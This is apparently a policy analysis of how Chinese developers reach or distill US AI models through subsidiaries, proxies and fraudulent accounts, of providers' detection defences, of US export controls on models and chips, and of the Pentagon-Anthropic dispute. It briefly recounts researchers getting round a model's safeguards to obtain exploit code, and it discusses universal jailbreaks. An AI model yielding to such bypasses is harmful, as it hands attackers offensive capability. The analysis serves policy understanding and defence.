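| Google | Not through AI Studio or the direct API | Web app and cloud service, but not AI Studio or the direct API | Yes | Yes, if they don't distill |

### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had been selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on its 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

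The 1260H list doesn't forbid OpenAI to sell to Alibaba, although press reports called the three companies "blacklisted". The list restricts the Defense Department's own purchases, as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains. Export controls didn't prevent the sales either, because they applied to particular organisations and places, and a subsidiary registered in Singapore counted as a Singaporean business. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

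OpenAI told the Financial Times that nationality alone shouldn't decide who gets access. It said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. In June, it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and reported them to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI made the suspension public only after the Financial Times contacted it. Google said that its policies forbid distillation, but conceded that geographic limits do little to stop a determined user.

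OpenAI's approach has one advantage: a company that signs up under its own name is easier to watch. Although Anthropic bars Alibaba completely, it says people linked to Alibaba copied Claude through fake accounts. A ban may encourage such users to hide. But Anthropic can close an account as soon as it learns who owns it, while OpenAI waits until it suspects misuse, and by then the customer may have collected a lot of answers.

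Anthropic's stricter rule didn't keep Chinese companies from using Claude. Another Financial Times investigation, as summarised by the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, found that the Chinese payments company Ant gave its staff corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks. Some companies' foreign subsidiaries got Claude through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. All this broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly no American or Chinese law. It isn't evidence of distillation, since the engineers may just have wanted help with their work.

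A company's rule can weaken when another company sells its product. Anthropic's ban also applies to Claude customers on Azure, but Microsoft tells them only that Anthropic's policy on supported regions "may apply".

### What each company in the chain can see

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou sends Claude a question. CNAS describes four kinds of clue that could show who is asking: the prompt itself, the identity attached to the account, the network the request comes from, and the account's behaviour over time. The route the request takes determines which companies see these clues.

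If a developer uses Anthropic's API directly, Anthropic sees all four. Anthropic has a strong reason to investigate, because helping a competitor copy Claude would cost it more than it earns from the account. But it sees only the requests made through its own service, so a developer that spreads its requests across Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft shows each company only part of what it is doing.

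If the engineer uses Claude through a **cloud provider**, the provider sees all four kinds of clue and Anthropic may see none. The provider has less reason than Anthropic to look closely, because it makes money whichever model the customer chooses, and the big providers also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Providers' privacy promises to customers can limit how they use the clues, even internally, and the evidence may be scattered among teams that rarely share information.

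A **router**, such as OpenRouter, gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single account. It can pass on requests under its own credentials and from its own network, so the company running the model sees a request from OpenRouter, and only OpenRouter knows which customer sent it. CNAS says routers have no obligation to share this information. OpenRouter has a setting that limits a customer to models whose makers allow distillation, but the customer has to turn it on. Some developers run routing software themselves, so no outside company holds a record that could identify them.

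Some proxy services forward their customers' requests, so they can read the prompts and may know who the customers are. Others only sell login details and know much less. They all make money by hiding their customers, so none has a reason to help Anthropic. One proxy that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients lists the cost of getting banned among its operating expenses.

The engineer also takes a risk by using a proxy. A proxy that forwards requests can read them, and if it is based in China, the security services can demand them. CNAS cites a congressional committee's finding that major proxies send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and concludes that the prompts reach organisations answerable to the Communist Party. This probably overstates what the telecoms companies can read, since such traffic is normally encrypted.

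The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 show how hard this makes enforcement. They averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which someone who programs with Claude every day could easily reach. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so a typical Moonshot account must have been much busier and easier to notice.

Banning accounts one by one did little to stop the proxy network, which ran more than 20,000 of them at once. Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together, which will be difficult for a company that sees only part of the traffic.

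### The defences and what they cost

Identity checks are the most obvious defence. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that since 8 July Anthropic has been able to ask personal-plan users for government identification and biometric data. Business subscriptions are exempt.

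Identity checks might have caught some of the ByteDance engineers, who had personal subscriptions, but they wouldn't have affected Ant's corporate accounts. An identity document doesn't show who someone works for or whether they are using the account for someone else. Anthropic can't just reject Chinese passports, because Chinese citizens living in Singapore or California are legitimate customers. The checks also require honest users to trust Anthropic with their biometric data, and its policy doesn't specify when it will ask for this data.

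Anthropic also checks technical details such as the time zone on a user's computer. The time zone too is weak evidence by itself, because Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia keep the same time as Beijing.

**Behavioural detection** means looking for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request isn't suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are. Some copying therefore has to happen before Anthropic can recognise it. Honest customers can also look suspicious, since a company testing its own software might send thousands of nearly identical prompts.

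Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many legitimate accounts, because they far outnumber fraudulent ones. If a provider had ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, a detector that caught 99 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would flag about 23,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,800 legitimate ones. About four out of five flagged customers would be innocent. The provider could reasonably ask all flagged customers for more information, but it would be unfair to punish them on this evidence alone.

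**Sharing intelligence** could reduce these mistakes by letting companies see more of each campaign. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, other companies helped it identify the Chinese developers by confirming that they had seen the same activity.

CNAS says that antitrust law is one of two areas of American law that slow information sharing between AI companies, since competitors who exchange information about customers could use it to shut out a rival. The government said in 2014 that properly designed sharing about cyber threats shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. But distillers can misuse a service open to customers without breaking into anything, so it isn't clear that these protections apply.

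The other is the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that restricts when providers may disclose customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this would let the whole industry share data routinely. CNAS wants officials to issue guidance, which could clarify the exception, but only Congress could widen it.

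CNAS would build the sharing system on the Frontier Model Forum, but in June the forum didn't include Elon Musk's xAI, and American agencies later said that DeepSeek had copied xAI's Grok too. Wider sharing would also make errors more serious, because if one company wrongly suspected a customer, that customer could lose access to every company in the system.

**Hiding the model's reasoning**, usually behind a summary, hasn't stopped copiers from reconstructing it well enough to train on. Providers could also leave more out of the answers, but this would make their products worse. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) points out that removing steps from a proof would harm a researcher as much as a copier.

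The most troubling option is to secretly alter answers. The American security agencies' September advisory suggests that providers subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training, but tell legitimate researchers about the changes. In tests, Javaheri and colleagues found that such defences can seem effective at first but fail once the copier trains the model further.

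Giving suspected users worse answers would harm honest customers more than banning them would. A customer who loses an account knows it and can complain, but one who gets slightly worse code or a subtly flawed analysis may never learn that the provider caused it. The Next Web makes this objection to the advisory, noting that the agencies recommend the practice for users whom the provider merely suspects. Routers make the problem worse, because a provider that suspects a router's account could end up giving bad answers to many unrelated businesses.

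### Signs that the defences are working

By late November 2026 there was some evidence that the defences had slowed Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but was running late. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The story says such safeguards have slowed Moonshot too.

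The safeguards may have contributed to only a fairly short delay at Z.AI. The company had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the same person expected a slip into 2027 because of new American limits on renting chips. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 in the meantime. These accounts are still better evidence than the providers' own statements, because they come from people who know the Chinese companies' plans. But those people spoke anonymously, and a company behind schedule might prefer to blame foreign restrictions rather than its own engineering.

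A company blocked by some providers can turn to others. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If those models are nearly as good for training, Moonshot has lost little. OpenAI and Anthropic have still protected their own work, but keeping American capabilities from Moonshot would require every American company with a strong model to be about equally strict.

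Most of these defences would do little against a government office that just wants to use Claude. A police unit that writes a daily report may need only one account and a few prompts a day, far less than the millions of answers a developer needs to distill Claude, so it wouldn't look like a distiller. It also has no use for Claude's hidden reasoning. Providers can best catch it by looking at what it asks for, such as help tracking dissidents.

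### Judging customers instead of countries

The Atlantic Council thinks that controls based only on lists of countries and companies will always be out of date, because companies can change their structure faster than governments can update the lists. It compares AI with spyware, the software that governments buy to break into people's phones. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, their agreement to restrict exports of weapons and technology with military uses. But some countries never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and spyware companies moved wherever the rules were weakest.

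The Council's *Mythical Beasts* project, which maps the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that companies regularly set up foreign subsidiaries to avoid restrictions. The Israeli company QuaDream used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. Investment also crossed borders, which made it hard to find out who really owned a company.

The comparison fits the Singapore subsidiaries quite well, but QuaDream was a seller trying to avoid its own government's rules. AI companies often want to enforce the limits, at least against copying, and can cut off a customer at any time. This should make AI easier to control than spyware, but AI companies have far more customers, so they can't investigate each one thoroughly.

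The Council wants the US government to regulate the whole market, including subsidiaries, resellers and investors. Resellers and business customers would have to disclose who ultimately owns them. The government would track the owners and senior staff of restricted companies, because people in the spyware business often reappear at new firms. It would also screen American investment abroad in offensive AI. The Council still wants export controls on frontier models, but not controls that rely only on lists.

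Ownership disclosure would help most with real companies, such as Ant's Singapore entity, and less with a proxy that signs up under thousands of false names. The proposal is also closer to Anthropic's policy than it sounds. Anthropic already checks who owns a company as well as where it is based, and it refuses every company under Chinese control, whatever that company does. OpenAI pays more attention to how customers behave, but it was willing to serve subsidiaries of companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. A provider following the Council's advice would have to know both who owns a customer and what the customer is doing.

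The Council also wants allied governments to join, since limits on three American companies achieve little if Chinese developers can get what they need through subsidiaries outside American jurisdiction. Singapore's help would be especially valuable because the subsidiaries in the Financial Times report are there, and CNAS's internet scans suggest that Singapore and Hong Kong are the main hubs for proxy services. Washington can expect much less help from Hong Kong, which is part of China.

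## Export controls on models, remote access and chips

A provider can turn away a Chinese company, but it can't make its competitors do the same. The US government can make them do so if its export rules apply to the product. The rules clearly apply to advanced chips. It is doubtful that they apply to answers from a model in an American data centre, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if they did.

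### What export law covers

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences. A company may need one even inside the United States, for example before it shows a controlled design to a foreign engineer in California.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the office receiving them is elsewhere. BIS repeated this in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could buy answers from OpenAI under its own name, but an exporter would need a BIS licence to send it a server with Nvidia's best chips.

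In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which also put the weights of advanced closed-weight models on the control list (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the control on weights as well. The change makes little difference to theft, since thieves would ignore licensing rules. It matters more for lawful transfers, such as an American company installing its model in a foreign data centre.

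It is unclear whether export controls cover remote use of a hosted model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer who uses software over the internet, without receiving its source code or the technology behind it, hasn't received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company that rented chips in a foreign data centre didn't receive an export.

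### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied to foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such letters to require a single company to get a licence for a particular item, without issuing a public rule.

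Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

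The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers essentially asked Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, gives a more alarming account, in which the technique gave access to Fable's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known.

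Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the attack demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while trying to get the order lifted, so it had a strong interest in the result. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge.

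### Two legal grounds and no ruling

The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

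Mayer Brown thinks the second ground had some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do in a cyberattack. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Both grounds also require the model to be subject to export controls, and the department had never before applied them to a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. The letter also depended on treating API access as an export, which was hard to reconcile with the three advisory opinions.

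On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable stayed restricted. The government restored access first to the model with fewer safeguards, presumably because it knew who the few users would be. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained another classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable returned the next day.

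The department's power to control access to a hosted model remains untested in court. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the model they worked with. It asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". But Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

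The government may not always need that power. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A developer has good reason to agree to such a request when a competitor has just suddenly lost its best product.

### What the order could have denied China

Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese customers, so the order could affect only Chinese users who had gained access through proxies or other workarounds. It cut off those with convincing American identities only because Anthropic could not block only foreigners and had to shut out everyone.

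The order could have slowed copying, although the government's known concern was the jailbreak. If Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, as Kratsios alleged, the order took away about half of the 37 days Moonshot had to do so before announcing K3. Moonshot could still have copied Opus 4.8 throughout that time.

If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the order denied China very little hacking ability, because a Chinese state hacker could have used Kimi K2.7 to find the flaws described in the Amazon report. Mythos's full hacking ability would have been more valuable, but Anthropic says that nobody had extracted it from Fable.

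The order's best defence is that officials couldn't be sure of this on 12 June. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. If the Amazon technique had been an early version of one, anyone with a proxy account might soon have had something close to Mythos. That risk could justify a short pause while CAISI tested the safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the government cut off allied governments' testers, who could have helped.

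The order interrupted one of those testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, while it was evaluating the models. The institute is also a partner that helps the United States judge Chinese models, and a month later it and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. After the European Union had negotiated for weeks, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access days later. Chatham House argues that cutting off allies in this way weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis involving AI.

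Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded by calling frontier models critical infrastructure that they needed more control over, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The direct harm was probably modest, since the models had been on sale for only three days and came back within three weeks. The order did more lasting damage by showing that the United States could withdraw a model from its allies without notice.

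In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) think very few other countries could afford to train their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power that developers use for such systems. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic machines and keep open-weight models in reserve. The reserve models may well be Chinese, since Chinese companies now lead in open weights. But Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the danger to allies' cyber defences lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings.

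### Bills that would change the law

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the legal question by letting BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, as well as for exporting them. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this power.

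The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. It wouldn't automatically restrict Claude, because it covers only items that are already subject to export rules, and BIS has just removed its one control written for frontier models. BIS would still have to decide which models to control. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish technical criteria in a category of the control list meant for new technologies, so that all developers would know in advance when they needed a licence.

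A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, deals with copying. Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it. The introduced version defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The definition applies only if the other model's developer also got around access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or broke terms that forbid training on the closed model's answers.

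A breach of terms is therefore enough, even if the developer signed up under its real name. This goes further than Fedasiuk, who wants to punish only fraud. The government could also infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, coordination or timing relative to another model's development. That would make it easier to act against a company that denies copying, but it could also catch a company that sent many requests for other reasons.

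The bill applies to developers from any foreign country, so it could cover the French company that CNAS's definition leaves out. It wouldn't directly apply to American start-ups, which partly answers Lambert's fear that new rules would mostly hurt them. It also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to users whom a provider's location rules exclude. It exempts services that only hide people's locations so that they can speak freely online.

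Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to determine who is running such attacks, which resellers help them, and which Chinese government agencies, if any, have given these companies material assistance. This last requirement might be the bill's most useful provision, because the American agencies' public advisory said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the attacks. The report to Congress would be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

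FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, says it would also create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. The bill had apparently gone no further by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

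*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another bipartisan proposal, a much milder October bill that would have NIST, the government's standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation. The guidance might help a small provider that can't afford its own investigators, but the bill wouldn't punish anyone.

### Sanctions that haven't come

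Even without a new law, the US government could already punish Chinese firms that copy AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. In April a House committee on China recommended that the Commerce Department consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. It also wanted distillation cases referred to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

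*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, despite the threats, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by October, nor issued a comprehensive policy against it. Hansen was still calling for such listings in November. Khawam argued that a president can use possible sanctions in bargaining, but that a threat becomes less effective if the companies keep copying and are not punished.

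A listing might also achieve less than its supporters expect. Moonshot's suppliers already need a licence to send it advanced chips. A listing could extend that requirement to ordinary American hardware and software, and might deter banks and foreign partners. But as long as BIS doesn't treat a model's answers as a controlled item, a listing wouldn't by itself stop an American company from selling Moonshot access to a model. For that reason, CNAS wants a separate emergency order.

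### The chip rule of 16 November

The government did act on computing power. On 16 November BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips in other countries. It took effect three days later.

The rule restricts where the chips go, so BIS could issue it without the Remote Access Security Act. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much computation chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres linked as a single system share one limit.

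Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it later starts using such chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit. Some operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide each case individually.

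BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's newest servers in Thailand. The rule also burdens allies. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, because another part of the rule makes it harder for them to get advanced chips made.

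The rule might also cover some sales of hosted models. According to Holland & Knight, it can apply when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains or provides models for a Chinese company. An American developer that rented a data centre in Singapore and served Alibaba's subsidiary from it might therefore trigger a licence requirement, but only if the subsidiary's use required computing power equivalent to 750 H100s. An office that writes a few reports a day with Claude would fall far below that threshold.

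The limit is low enough to hinder the training of very large models. Pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.7 million hours of chip time, spread over about 55 days. On 750 chips of the same kind, it would have taken 150 days. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as V3, so training a model like it on so few chips would presumably take far longer. Developers could try to combine several small data centres, but centres linked into one system would share a single limit.

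### Chips or accounts

The first reports suggest that losing rented chips would hurt Chinese developers badly. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in late November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reported. This forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cut-off. The rule allows licences and small amounts of rented computing, so the actual delay may be shorter.

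If Moonshot released a major model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest major model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. It would probably fall further than that because it would have less computing power to train each model, though smaller updates between major releases could make up some of the loss.

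VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) compares the effects of limiting remote computing and blocking distillation. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects blocking distillation to have the quicker effect because it disrupts post-training, which developers rely on for intermediate releases. He thinks limits on remote computing will do more to delay flagship models, which need large pre-training runs.

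Z.AI's recent releases fit this only partly. GLM-5.4, released in November, builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, whereas the delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion. One would expect the larger model to be delayed if computing power were the main obstacle, but safeguards against distillation reportedly contributed to the delay too.

Other developers may suffer less. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than their competitors do. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. China still struggles to provide enough computing power for training. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs almost as well as those of leading Western developers. If they can, the November rule will only have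 delayed Chinese developers.

Chips are easier to control than accounts in several ways. A training run needs thousands of expensive machines that only a few companies make, and a data centre can't easily hide such a large customer for long. Someone copying a model by collecting its answers can spread the requests over thousands of accounts that look like those of ordinary programmers. Chips can be smuggled, but the US government has clear legal power over their export and decades of experience enforcing such rules, and it has neither for a model's answers.

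However, chip controls don't stop a police office or weapons researcher from using Claude directly. They also do little to limit the use of existing Chinese models, which a ministry can run on far fewer chips than it would take to train them. They affect the next Chinese models, by making them weaker or delaying them. Controls on model access can limit both direct use and copying, if they work.

FDD Action calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls, because developers can copy American models instead of doing all the training themselves. A developer that loses its rented chips has more reason to copy, since training on good worked solutions saves computing power. Tighter chip controls could therefore lead to more attempts at copying, even if each developer has fewer chips to train on what it collects.

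### The chips Washington agreed to sell

Critics find it inconsistent that the administration ordered Anthropic to shut out foreigners while allowing advanced chips to go to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, a BIS rule replaced a stricter policy with case-by-case review of applications. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, complained that the "same BIS that stopped Fable and Mythos" had a permissive policy on selling high-end chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

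The numbers support much of this criticism. In November, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. They show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba was to get 75,000 and Tencent 150,000. Alibaba's share is about 100 times the number of chips that a foreign data centre may now use to serve Chinese companies without a licence. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military ties.

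According to BIS (2026), exporters had to show that the sales wouldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the product. BIS said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. That is a coherent reason to sell chips, but it is also a reason to sell access to models. American companies can cut off that access at any time, but they can't take back a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre.

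None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. So the inconsistency has been mainly in policy, and it hasn't yet given Chinese developers hundreds of thousands of chips. The administration has also become stricter since then. A week after the rule on rented chips, it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

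Congress may go further. Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and both parties' House leaders support the idea. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It would take away much of the administration's freedom to switch between restricting Chinese companies and approving sales to them.

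## What a rule-breaking rival implies for usage rules and international agreements

Even if the Chinese state would ignore an American company's rules whenever it could use or copy the company's model, that alone wouldn't show how the United States should respond, because it doesn't establish what any response would achieve. Some people conclude from it that the United States should deny China access. Others conclude that American forces shouldn't accept limits that China ignores, or that the two countries should negotiate rules that bind them both.

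### Denying access

A ban on Chinese customers is a usage rule, so a state that ignores usage rules will ignore the ban too. People who argue for denying access therefore need evidence that measures other than rules, such as identity checks or chip controls, would keep out enough users or slow copying enough to justify the burden on everyone else.

It also needs evidence that the loss would hurt China. In *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, Tom's Hardware guesses that the weapons researchers in Anthropic's September report used Claude because it was better or more convenient for programming than the Chinese models they could get. It also speculates that Claude could provide more information about American military technology because it was trained on so much English text. Losing Claude would probably have slowed these researchers down, but perhaps not by much.

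A successful ban on such users would also leave Americans knowing less about what the PLA's researchers are doing. Anthropic learned that someone was writing targeting software for a Taiwan scenario only because that person was using Claude. If the researcher had used a Chinese model, no American company would have seen the work. Still, that is a poor reason to leave a weapons designer's account open.

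Not all officials who firmly believe that China breaks the rules want to close access broadly. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the Trump administration as backing open-weight models the same week it accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The idea that the United States should drop its own limits was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. According to Rosen's Oxford University commentary, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took charge of its AI work a month later. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he couldn't do with Claude, including planning missile strikes.

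Michael spent three months negotiating. He says that Anthropic kept offering exceptions, but that he couldn't foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

By then Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes a court opinion that describes them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses, but Amodei refused.

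The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic hand over an unrestricted version of Claude (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, although OpenAI negotiated some safeguards.

### Michael's case

Michael argues that the military has to be ready for whatever China does. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he says the Pentagon will never promise a company in writing that it won't be able to defend the country. He also argues that companies shouldn't make military policy. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*, he says it is "not democratic" for a company to add its own restrictions to the laws that Congress passes and the Pentagon obeys.

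Only the argument about readiness depends on what China does. Even if Chinese forces kept every rule, Michael could still object that it is undemocratic for a company to decide how American forces may fight. That objection would no longer apply if Congress banned the same two uses, whatever China did.

Michael told CBS that laws and Pentagon policies already bar the uses that worry Anthropic, and he offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in the contract. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's wording would have let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Rosen points out that the main American policy on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon directive, which the department can change without Congress. But she does agree with Michael that company contracts are no substitute for proper rules.

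Emelia Probasco of CSET told DefenseScoop that the dispute was "a tussle over control and power" and that she saw no real security concern in it. She thought it reasonable for Anthropic to ask how the military was using a new technology that fails in unpredictable ways.

Officials have seldom connected the dispute to Chinese copying. The clearest link is in the published highlights of *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), an All-In podcast episode with Michael. The highlights attribute to him the remark that "your models are getting stolen by the Chinese", who will remove the guardrails and use the models against the United States. Most of his other public examples involve Chinese missiles or drone swarms.

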